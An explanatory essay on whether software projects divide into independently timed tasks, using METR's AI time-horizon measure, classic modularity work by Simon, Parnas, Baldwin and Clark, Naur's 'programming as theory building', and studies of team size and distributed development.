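# Can software development be divided into independently measured tasks?

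## What it means to treat software work as a sum of measured tasks

Software development is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and maintaining it. Teams divide that work into tasks, and managers have long planned and priced projects from lists of tasks. Dividing work this way now also matters for measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The time horizon, a widely followed measure, scores an AI system by the length of the software tasks it can complete, and forecasters extend the results to projects that take people months or years. In doing so, they make an assumption about software as well as about AI, namely that a large project is roughly the sum of tasks that could be measured separately.

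### What a large project consists of

A *project* is all the work that leads to a working program, or to a major change in one. A *task* is a piece of that work with its own goal. Projects vary greatly in size. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, the engineer Steve Newman describes two he helped lead. Three people wrote the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year of work. Dozens of engineers worked on Scalyr, a system for analysing web servers' activity logs, over ten years, for a total of roughly 100 person-years.

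Writing code is only part of software work. IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the contents list of a professional guide to the field, has 18 areas. Requirements work means finding out what users need and settling conflicts between their wishes. In architecture and design, developers decide on the main components and how they will connect. Programmers then write and integrate the components, reviewers read the code, and testers try single units before they try the whole system. After release come operations (keeping the program running) and maintenance (correcting and adapting it, often years later and often by people who did not write it). In practice, the sequence is less orderly. The guide has an entry on the "iterative nature" of requirements, because teams often build something and only then find out that they should have built something different.

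It also has separate entries for unit testing and integration testing, because two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together. The *interface* between two parts of a program is what the code in one must assume about the other in order to use it. A checkout page may need to assume only that the pricing component accepts an order number and returns an amount in cents. If that component returns dollars, the code on each side can work as its programmer intended and the customer still pays the wrong amount.

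Coding takes up less of a developer's week than outsiders might guess. *Time Warp* (2025) asked Microsoft developers how they spent their time. Meetings and other communication took about 12%, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%, with the rest spread over smaller activities. The share for coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two surveys that put it at 16% and another source that puts it above 60% when debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and similar work are included. Still, a list of coding tasks would miss a good part of the week, including time people spend telling each other what they have decided about their own part of the program.

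Teams usually keep the list as "tickets", short entries that each describe one piece of work, sometimes under a design document that explains how the pieces fit. CodeSignal's training course *Parallel Execution and Handoffs* contains a typical small plan. The first task is to create the database model. The next two tasks, writing the code that talks to the database and defining how data will look to other programs, depend on the first but not on each other, so two people can do them at once. The last task depends on both. According to the course, splitting the work this way shortens the schedule while "the total work hours remain the same". This is a reasonable simplification for teaching people to schedule, but it is a strong claim about software.

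### Three claims inside one word

When people call a project decomposable, they may mean only that it allows *decomposition*: someone can split it into parts that different workers, or one worker at different times, can complete. Nearly every large project allows this, since teams split them every day. But the word often implies three further claims.

*Separability* means that a worker can do one part well without knowing how anyone did, or will do, the others. *Additivity* means that the times of the parts, each measured alone, sum to the time of the whole. *Measurement independence* means that each task is as difficult inside its project as it is in isolation.

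An invented example shows how the time a project takes can differ from the sum of its tasks' times when each is measured separately. A shop's website needs two changes. Task A stores a delivery date with every order, and task B adds a page where customers can view their past orders. Working in a fresh copy of the code, a developer needs 4 hours to do A alone or 6 hours to do B alone. In the real project, one developer does A and then B. While doing A she learns how the site's database works and how to test against it, so B takes her only 4 hours. Then she runs the two together on real orders and finds that A stores the dates in a form that B's page cannot sort. Converting the stored records and adjusting the code takes another 5 hours. The project takes 13 hours in total, while the isolated times sum to 10.

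Those last 5 hours belong to neither task. A did what its ticket asked and so did B, and no stopwatch on either one alone would have caught the cost of joining them. In symbols, let *t* be each task's isolated time, *d* the change in that time when someone does the task inside the project, and *c* the hours that belong to no task. Then

project time = (sum of all *t*) + (sum of all *d*) + *c*

which in this case gives 10 − 2 + 5 = 13. Measurement independence, as far as hours go, requires every *d* to be zero. Additivity asks for less, only that the *d* terms and *c* cancel. Separability has no symbol of its own, though where it fails the damage tends to turn up in *c*.

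Small changes to the example leave any one of the conditions standing while the other two fall:

| Version of the example | Hours on A | Hours on B | Hours on the mismatch | Project total | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | None of the three |
| The parts fit at once | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Separability only |
| A teaches nothing useful for B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 | Measurement independence only |
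| The mismatch is cheap to repair | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Additivity only |

If the parts fit together immediately, someone who hadn't done A could have done B just as well but more slowly, so the isolated times overstate the project. If doing A doesn't help with B, both isolated times are exactly right, but their sum is still 5 hours short. A short repair makes it hard to check the task list against experience. The estimate and the actual time are both 10 hours, so the list looks sound, even though its figure for B was 2 hours too high and it omitted 2 hours of repair.

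The project's length also depends on how many developers work on it and whether one counts labour or elapsed time. Suppose two developers start A and B at the same moment. Neither learns from the other, so B takes 6 hours again, and repairing the mismatch still takes 5. The project then requires 15 hours of labour and, if one person does the repair, finishes 11 hours after the start. One developer doing both tasks takes 13 hours by either measure.

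Each of these terms has come up in research on AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) builds longer test tasks by joining several independent ones into a single workflow, and it adds an explicit term for coordination, which covers the extra actions needed to switch between tasks, check across them and track the status of each. So *c* can exceed zero even when the parts are unrelated. This overhead is a count of actions in a benchmark's design, so it doesn't estimate the hours a software team would lose. The savings from learning are harder to see, because a benchmark that scores an agent on independent tasks cannot detect whether doing one task made the agent better at the next, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out.

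Even the time a single task takes in isolation depends on whether you count the hours a person needs to become familiar with the code. A footnote to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that leaving these hours out of one set of estimates had a large effect on the short tasks. Without them, a quick fix looks very quick. But if they are included, a sum over fifty tasks in one codebase counts the same introduction fifty times, when a developer who stayed on the project would need most of it only once.

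Difficulty also depends on how likely a worker is to fail, not just on hours. For a series of tasks, the chances of success are multiplied. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time. If doing the repairs together makes them no harder, the agent should complete all four about 41% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41. Measurement independence predicts this drop from 80% to 41%, so the drop is not evidence against it. If the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, the extra failures would need another explanation. Earlier edits might have damaged the code that later repairs depend on, or the agent might have lost track of its goal. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which happened.

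### Why the time horizon depends on the answer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the *human time* of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR times people doing the task or, failing that, uses expert estimates. The skilled person is a *low-context worker*, meaning someone new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the time horizon on human time.

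An AI system's *time horizon* is how long a task can take a skilled person for the system to have a given probability of completing it, usually 50%, as estimated from a curve fitted to the system's results. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, however long the system itself takes.

The measure depends on giving each task one length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) observes that the original analysis treats that length as precisely known, despite several kinds of uncertainty. For long tasks, the length is mostly an estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Tasks of the same length can also involve very different work. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent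 renames in a codebase with a change that must be made first in the database's structure, then in the storage code, the interface and finally the programs that use it. The renames involve more separate steps, but an early mistake in the database change affects everything after it. Both could take a person the same amount of time. METR excludes the clearest cases by not counting work that splits trivially into independent pieces as one long task, but the remaining tasks can still vary widely in how much their steps depend on each other.

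This matters because people read the time horizon as a fact about projects, not only about METR's tasks. The 2025 version of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, since revised, gives two forecasters' estimates of the time horizon an AI system would need to count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The central estimates differ by a factor of 80, a little over six doublings. Newman doubts that projects divide at all cleanly into tasks, but he still used the same scale for his own forecast, counting about 16 doublings from two-hour tasks to projects of 100 person-years.

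The gap between the tasks and the projects has shrunk but remains large. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the frontier time horizon at about one working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A few more doublings would bring it to lengths at which people seldom work alone. A researcher on the original study had already pointed out in January that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long human work involves collaboration. The tasks therefore cannot show whether a three-year time horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, and METR (2026) concedes that "there is no right answer" to that question.

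### The main positions

Newman holds that large projects do not split cleanly into tasks, because what a developer learns on one task keeps changing how the others should be done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that many long software projects may be bundles of few-week tasks. In that case, she says, AI systems that reliably handle 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size, though she doubts that this will fully work. A colleague of hers proposes measuring work by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need, arguing that the team's time better reflects how hard the work intrinsically is.

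Peng and colleagues would keep human time but also report the number of required steps and the depth of the chain connecting them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees the problem as more with the AI system than with the tasks. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* emphasises that people usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, while an AI system beyond its time horizon stops improving. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to reject the extrapolation. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates derived from benchmarks exceed the time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google by factors of 33 and 41.

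## Arguments from software design for and against dividing the work

Programmers had reasons to divide large programs long before anyone scored AI systems by the length of their tasks. The classic texts are about how people can finish a complicated design and still be able to change it afterwards, and they contain hardly any timings. They make a good case for separability, meaning that one person can work on a part without knowing much about the rest. They don't show that the hours for the parts add up to the hours for the whole, though they are easily read that way.

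### Watches, safes and insulated rooms

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, compares two imaginary watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them while they work. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so if he puts down an unfinished one to take a call, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When he takes a call, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

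Suppose the chance of a call is 1% for each part that either man adds. Tempus finishes a watch only when 1,000 additions in a row go undisturbed, which happens about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora's assemblies have ten parts each, so about nine attempts in ten succeed (0.99¹⁰). He has to complete 111 of them per watch: 100 small ones, 10 bigger ones and the watch itself. But a call costs him about 5 parts' worth of work on average, while it costs Tempus about 100. Simon multiplies the three ratios,

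1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4,000

and concludes that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. On Simon's own assumptions the answer should be closer to 2,000. His formula charges Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten. The exact expected number of additions for an assembly of *n* parts is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01, which comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and about 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies together. Tempus is still ruined.

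If the phone never rings, though, Tempus is faster. He needs 1,000 additions, while Hora needs 1,110 because he also has to join his subassemblies to each other. A list of the 100 small subassemblies would leave out those last 110 steps. Dividing the work makes it 11% longer and is worthwhile only because it limits how much work one interruption can destroy. This is a strong argument for decomposition, but it doesn't support additivity. Simon also assumes that sound subassemblies will make a working watch, whereas the developer whose stored delivery dates would not sort had roughly the opposite experience, with sound pieces that failed when joined.

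Simon's example of a safe is closer to how programmers work. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Each click confirms that one dial is correct, however the others are set. Unit tests give programmers a similar but less dependable check on one part of a program. The benefit of dividing a program therefore depends a good deal on how much a test of one part reveals about the whole.

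Few real systems have parts that don't affect each other at all. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the links between its parts are weak but not negligible, and he uses a building as an example. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.

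This resembles a common experience with software. A programmer can work on the payment code for an afternoon without considering changes elsewhere in the program, but over a year those changes affect her work. If the analogy is sound, tasks of a few hours are the easiest to separate, and a benchmark made up of such tasks samples software work where it divides most easily. It is only an analogy, though, because Simon's mathematical result concerns how quantities like temperature settle down and does not cover a worker's hours. He also admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thinks they are common in nature because systems with stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. Programmers, however, have to decide for themselves how to divide a program.

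### One program, divided twice

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, shows how much the choice of where to divide a program matters. His example is a program that makes a keyword index. It takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Time and tide" also becomes "and tide Time" and "tide Time and". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

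Parnas treats a *module* as a responsibility that someone takes on rather than a stretch of code, so he is writing about how to divide the work. He thinks most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each step a module. In his example, one module reads the lines into memory, others make the shifted versions, sort them and print them, and a master module calls each in turn. The modules share tables in memory, so every programmer has to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

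Parnas prefers to begin with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change. He gives each decision to one module and keeps it out of the others, which he calls *information hiding*. The program now has a separate line-storage module, and only that module's code depends on how the computer stores the text. When the code for sorting needs, say, the third character of the second word in line 40, it calls a function that returns that character. Parnas then goes through five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse:

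| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite if each module is a step | Modules to rewrite if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | Shifter, alphabetiser, output | Shifter |
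| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

Information hiding also lets people start earlier, because groups whose modules each hide a decision only have to agree on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions. When the modules are processing steps, the groups have to design the shared tables together, which Parnas considers a major part of the whole job.

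Dividing a program into modules can slow it down. A program that calls a function for every character spends much of its time on the calls, and Parnas wanted a special tool that would merge the modules' code before the program ran. Compilers now do much of this automatically. The trade-off also exists outside software. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), writers on product design favour modular products where flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance.

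Foresight is a harder requirement to meet. Someone has to guess which decisions will change and put no more into each interface than the other programmers need. Parnas did not quite manage this even in his own example. He specified the order in which the shifter lists the shifted lines, and later recognized this as a design error. The other modules did not need that guarantee, and it ruled out some sensible designs, such as a shifter that produces the lines already in alphabetical order.

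This gives only limited support for adding up task times, because Parnas counted modules, not hours, and rewriting one module can take longer than making small edits to five. He also says that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so none of the difficulties that lead people to modular programming really arise in it. He does establish that separability depends on how someone divided the project. The two versions could even be identical once they are running, so nobody can tell by inspecting a finished program how separable the work on it was.

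Another of Parnas's examples shows a problem with measuring tasks independently. He had divided up a translator for a small programming language by the same method, and he found that the division suited several quite different kinds of translator. Many of the routines needed only slight changes to work in any of them. Programmers hope for this kind of reuse from good modules, but it means that a later task can take much less work than the same task in a fresh codebase, and how much less depends on how well someone did the earlier tasks.

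### Fixing the interfaces first

The business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark based a theory of how whole industries design products on a similar idea. Their central concept is the *design rule*, a decision that designers make early and everyone then follows. An interface between two parts of a program is a design rule. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, a module is "visible" if it contains such rules and "hidden" if the decisions inside it do not affect other modules.

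A chart called the *design structure matrix* shows the effect of a design rule. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, explain how to read one. Each task has a row and a column, and a mark in its row means that it needs information from the task in that column. If two tasks each need information from the other, they are *coupled*, and the people doing them will have to exchange information repeatedly. If all the marks lie below the diagonal, every task needs information only from earlier tasks, so the tasks can be done in order without returning to earlier ones.

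Take the shop's website again, and suppose that four pieces of work involve delivery dates. Someone has to choose a format for the dates (F), store a date with each order (S), build the page of past orders (P) and send customers a reminder email before delivery (E). If nobody settles the format in advance, the matrix might look like this:

| Task | F | S | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: choose the date format | – | X | X | X |
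| S: store the dates | X | – | | |
| P: build the page of past orders | X | X | – | |
| E: send the reminder email | X | X | | – |

The best format depends on what the database can hold, how the page sorts orders and when the email goes out, so row F has three marks. The other tasks also depend on the format, and the code for the page and the email reads the stored records directly. All four tasks are coupled, because a change in any of them can affect the others through the format.

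Now suppose a lead developer announces two rules on the first morning. Every date has the form year-month-day, and any code that needs a date gets it by calling a single function with the order number.

| Task | F | S | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: choose the date format | – | | | |
| S: store the dates | X | – | | |
| P: build the page of past orders | X | | – | |
| E: send the reminder email | X | | | – |

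The page and the email now depend only on what the function returns, not on how the storage code works. Three of the eight marks remain, all below the diagonal, and three people can do the remaining tasks at the same time.

But row F is empty only because the lead developer already knew what the other tasks would need. If the reminder has to go out exactly 24 hours before the van arrives, the rule should have included the hour. The mark in row F under E comes back, and because everyone has relied on the rule by then, all three tasks may need changes. More generally, Baldwin (2007) argues in *Where do transactions come from?* that people need detailed knowledge of dependencies before they can cut them with design rules, and that they may not have it.

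Her example is a car manufacturer that wanted a new plastic for its interiors in 1994. The manufacturer gave the plastic company eight requirements, each with its own test, which covered most of what the two groups of designers would otherwise have had to discuss. They did not cover a "rich, lustrous appearance", which turned out to be essential to the manufacturer, although its designers could not define it, measure it or test for it. The two firms sent samples back and forth until they found something that looked right. Software has many requirements like this, such as "the page should feel fast" and "the code should be easy to maintain".

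Even specialists overlook dependencies. Cai and Sullivan (2005), in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, built a tool that derives a design structure matrix from a logical description of a design. They tested it on Parnas's small index program and a model of a web service, and in both cases found oversights in matrices that researchers had already published. They also found that Baldwin and Clark's model left out the indirect costs of replacing a module, which arise when one change forces a chain of others. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, had earlier used Baldwin and Clark's theory to value Parnas's two designs, with results consistent with his conclusions. So the theory gives the right comparison, but the published list of dependencies was incomplete even for a program that small.

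The approach is still practical. IBM used design rules to split its System/360 computers of the 1960s into a small core and about 25 modules, and the rules worked well enough that other firms began selling disk drives that customers could plug straight in. Interfaces can also be defined after a system is built. Baldwin describes a software company that had scattered components licensed from another firm throughout its platform. When the licence was about to expire, a team of engineers moved the components into a separate module and left nothing in the platform that depended on them. In both cases people created the separability on purpose, and the work of creating it belongs to no single module.

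A manager can't estimate the length of a project from such a matrix in its original form, because it contains no times. Eppinger and colleagues added them, putting each task's duration on the diagonal and the strength of each dependence elsewhere. In one of their models, people work on coupled tasks in parallel, and each round of work forces them to redo a fraction of what they have just done. Suppose that two coupled tasks take 10 hours each in isolation and that the fraction is one half. Each task then takes 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 hours, so the pair takes 40 hours of work instead of 20. With a fraction of one fifth, the pair takes 25. If a design rule that takes 3 hours to work out removes the rework entirely, the total is 23.

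Good interfaces can therefore bring the total hours of labour much closer to the sum of the isolated times, but the theory does not imply that the two will be equal. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists three purposes of dividing a design into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to accommodate future uncertainty. A project can achieve all three and still need more hours of labour than that sum.

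Timing each group of coupled tasks as one long task gives the correct sum. Eppinger and colleagues show that merging the coupled tasks in one of their examples turns a set of twelve tasks into an ordered sequence of seven, but they advise against it because it hides the design problem from the people who have to solve it. Merging also makes measurement harder, because the merged tasks are longer, and METR has mostly had to estimate times for long tasks instead of timing people.

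### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

Some dependencies never get into a matrix because nobody has put them into words. In an interview with The Innovation Show, Clark gives the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that vibrated apart on the test track. The company's decades of unwritten knowledge about how to fit the parts of big cars together no longer applied.

Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thinks that knowledge of this kind is the main thing programmers produce. He calls it a *theory*, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense: someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code deals with in the outside world and why the code is the way it is, and can find a good way to change it when the world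 changes. Naur regards the code and its documentation as secondary products that cannot contain the theory. To choose a good change, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur believes no set of criteria can capture such resemblances, any more than it could capture the likeness between two faces or tunes.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B received the full program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. It then sent group A its proposals for adding the new features to review. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that the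 documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

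Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, in some cases since its design, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

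Naur concludes that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs, and that nobody can revive it from the documents alone. He would rather have a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more. He also argues that a theory has no natural division into parts, so a manager cannot assign it piece by piece.

If Naur is right, separability can fail without any test catching it. Group B's patched compiler might well have translated every program correctly, and the damage would have appeared only when later changes were harder to make. Measurement independence would also fail, because a change that takes group A an hour might take a low-context worker a week, and METR's human times are for the low-context worker. Additivity would fail because no ticket includes the hours spent learning a program's theory. Naur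 thinks that newcomers can learn it only by working closely with people who already have it, which takes up the time of both. This is one reason for Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

One reply to Naur is that programmers should write more down. Balbir Barn and Tony Clark, who discuss his view in a paper on software models, argue that people must be able to state a program's theory independently of the program. Otherwise, they say, people couldn't check the theory against the requirements until they had built the whole program, which would be too late. This is a good reason to want written theories, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

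But Naur's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Group B overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, so a good part of the relevant knowledge was on paper and group B failed to apply it. That doesn't show that nobody could have written the theory down. Naur complains, fairly, that the advocates of programming methods have not tested them in controlled experiments, but he has only two anecdotes himself. And as long as group A was reviewing the proposals, group B got the compiler it wanted. A few people with the theory could apparently supervise a larger number without it, which is enough for decomposition even if it falls short of separability.

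AI systems can take in a large body of code and notes much faster than a person can, provided that the notes are reasonably clear. This saves much of the time a newcomer spends reading. It is less clear that it solves group B's problem, because group B had the documents and was highly motivated to use them. An AI system that reads everything in a minute may still add a patch where someone from group A would have used what was already there.

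### What one task teaches about the next

Naur is mostly concerned with people who arrive when a program already exists, while Newman's objection in Second Thoughts applies while the original developers are still at work. Newman writes that besides producing code, finishing a subtask may teach him something about the rest of the codebase, give him a handy way to test a certain kind of operation, or show him something about the data. Some of these lessons are too small to matter alone, but twenty of them from different parts of a project can eventually lead him to rethink his entire approach. The lessons can't accumulate this way if a separate AI agent does each subtask and its memory is then wiped.

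Newman thinks this matters more as projects grow, and he compares two of his own. Writely, the forerunner of Google Docs, took one person-year, and its three developers split the work by component. Newman wrote the server that stored the documents, Claudia Carpenter made the toolbar and other controls, and Sam Schillace built the web page that tied everything together. Some parts were hard, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But the whole system was easy to keep in mind, and the three fixed problems as they came up without thinking much about the long term.

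Scalyr, a very different project, took roughly 100 person-years and ran on thousands of servers. Its engineers could not have kept up by fixing faults one at a time, so they had to look over a month's worth of problems, spot a pattern and find one change that would prevent the whole category. Seemingly minor code edits could disrupt the flow of work between servers and slow the product down. Midway through, the largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product, and spent several years rebuilding around that. A task list from the first year would have contained very little of this work.

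Adding up the times for separate tasks can overstate the total work, because an engineer who finds a pattern among several faults may be able to prevent them all with one change. Suppose that ten faults would take 3 hours each to fix separately, and that one 8-hour change prevents all ten. The separate times add up to 30 hours, but an experienced engineer can do the job in 8, plus whatever time she spends finding the pattern. She cannot find it if she sees only one ticket at a time.

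Size may not explain all of the contrast between the two projects. Newman describes them from memory, and they differ in other ways. Writely was an early test version, while Scalyr was an established business with paying customers and strict performance goals. A small system that has to run reliably for ten years might need many of the same skills as Scalyr. The example counts against measurement independence and additivity, and against separability to the extent that someone without the accumulated lessons would have done the later parts worse. It is not evidence against decomposition, because Scalyr's dozens of engineers divided up their work every day.

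How easily a project can be divided may also depend on the field. One reader of Newman's essay, who works on language-model research, replied that a typical project there takes three or four months and that even the longer ones are "highly decomposable". The reader therefore expected AI research to be easier to automate than software engineering. If the reader is right, Newman's objection would be weaker for AI research than for a product like Scalyr.

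The general reply to Newman is that an agent doesn't have to forget, because it can leave notes and the next agent can read all of them before starting. This should work well for a testing trick, for example, which fits in a sentence. It works less well for the small nudges, because nobody knows at the time that they will matter. A team could instead keep a complete log and let a later agent search it for patterns. Newman found that the AI systems of late 2025 lacked skills this would require, including picking out relevant details from a mass of information, but that was a limitation of those systems and isn't inherent to software.

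If the notes do work, they make separate agents viable but undermine separate measurements. An agent that begins its fiftieth task with a good record of the other forty-nine is no longer a low-context worker, and its task differs from the one that somebody timed in isolation. The task might be much easier, because someone has already solved the awkward parts, or harder, because the agent has to respect forty-nine earlier decisions, some of them mistaken.

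## What records of human software projects show

Design theory offers reasons why the parts of a project might not add up to the whole, but hardly any measurements. Companies and open-source projects have many measurements, because the systems that store their code also record who changed what and when. Researchers have used these records to study what happens when more people, sites or teams share the work. Few of them set out to test whether the parts add up, so most of the evidence is indirect.

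### Adding people to a project

Fred Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, distinguishes work that people can divide among themselves from work that they can't. Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, objects to measuring the size of a job in man-months. Three people working for four months and 12 people working for one month both count as 12 man-months. But the 12 will finish the same job in a month only if they can divide it up and never need to talk to each other, as is roughly true of people picking cotton. A job whose steps have to follow one another takes just as long however many people join. Brooks thinks that many software tasks are like this, because debugging is sequential. People can share other programming work, but they have to spend extra time on training and communication.

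Training time grows in proportion to the number of people. Communication time can grow much faster, because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225. Suppose every pair has to talk for half an hour a week and everyone works 40 hours. In the team of 5, each person spends 2 hours talking, which leaves the team 190 hours for everything else. In the team of 50, each person spends 24.5 hours talking, which leaves the team 775 hours. Ten times as many people therefore get about four times as much done. On these assumptions the best size is about 40, and beyond that each new person takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes.

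Few organisations let everyone talk to everyone. If the 50 people form ten teams of 5 and only the team leaders talk across teams, 145 pairs of people talk instead of 1,225. This works only if the work is separable enough that the other 40 people can do their jobs without knowing what other teams are doing.

Brooks illustrates his law, that adding people to a late project makes it later, with an example. A manager estimates a job at 12 man-months and gives it to three people for four months, but the first month's work takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 man-months remain, and the three will finish at the end of the fifth month. Suppose the manager instead adds two people after the second month, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people make progress that month, leaving 7 man-months of work, which the team of five would finish in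 another 1.4 months. The project would take 4.4 months in total, longer than planned but less than the five months it would take without the new people.

So training time alone does not produce Brooks's law, even in his own example, and he admits to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he states the law. He also says that the team has to divide the work again, loses some of what it has already done and needs more time for testing. These losses would have to exceed 3 man-months before the new people made the project later, and he gives no figures for them. The new people more clearly increase the total labour for the same job, from 15 man-months to at least 18.

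Later researchers looked for a similar effect in open-source projects, and their results conflict. One group studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that each person produced less in larger teams. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that a team's output can grow faster than its membership. It contrasts the earlier sample of very popular projects, with over 50 active developers, with a random sample. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study, of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. Output in these projects also grew faster than team size, but the effect was weaker in teams of more than 10.

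Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, investigated why such similar studies disagree. They began with records of 125 million repositories (stores of code and its history) on GitHub. Most were personal, inactive, tiny or copies of others, and only 1.4% remained as original collaborative projects. They picked 201 of these, with teams of 2 to more than 1,000 people, and made sure that large teams were well represented. Output per person fell strongly as teams grew, and changes in who edited whose code could explain the fall. Less careful choices of projects and measures could make output per person appear to rise with team size.

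This is probably the best of these tests, but output per person can fall without anyone slowing down. Open-source projects attract many occasional contributors. If four regular developers make 100 changes each and 16 other people then contribute 5 each, the average drops from 100 to 24 while the total rises from 400 to 480. Comparisons of large and small teams also don't tell us much about adding people to a project that is already late. The software used to extract the data can also affect the results. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) used four extraction tools to repeat three influential studies of how developers work together, and the choice of tool was enough to change the conclusion of one study.

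### Changes that cross sites and teams

Company records show single tasks in more detail. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, studied two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent, each with offices in several countries. Developers there did all their work under "modification requests", which are much like tickets. The researchers counted the days between the first and last submission of code for every software change over two years, 2,227 in one department and 4,974 in the other.

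In the first department, a change took an average of about 5 days when everyone involved worked at the same site and 12.7 days when they worked at two or more. In the second, the averages were 7 and 18 days. But after a statistical model accounted for the number of people, the size of the change and how many modules it touched, working across sites made no significant difference to the time taken. Changes that crossed sites tended to involve more people, and changes that involved more people took longer. Herbsleb (2016), in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, suggests that more people might be involved because someone assigns the work to the wrong person at a distant site, or to a person who can do only part of it, and then has to bring in others.

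In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Windows Vista components built at one location with components built at several. They found a negligible difference in failures after release, which shrank further when they accounted for the number of developers.

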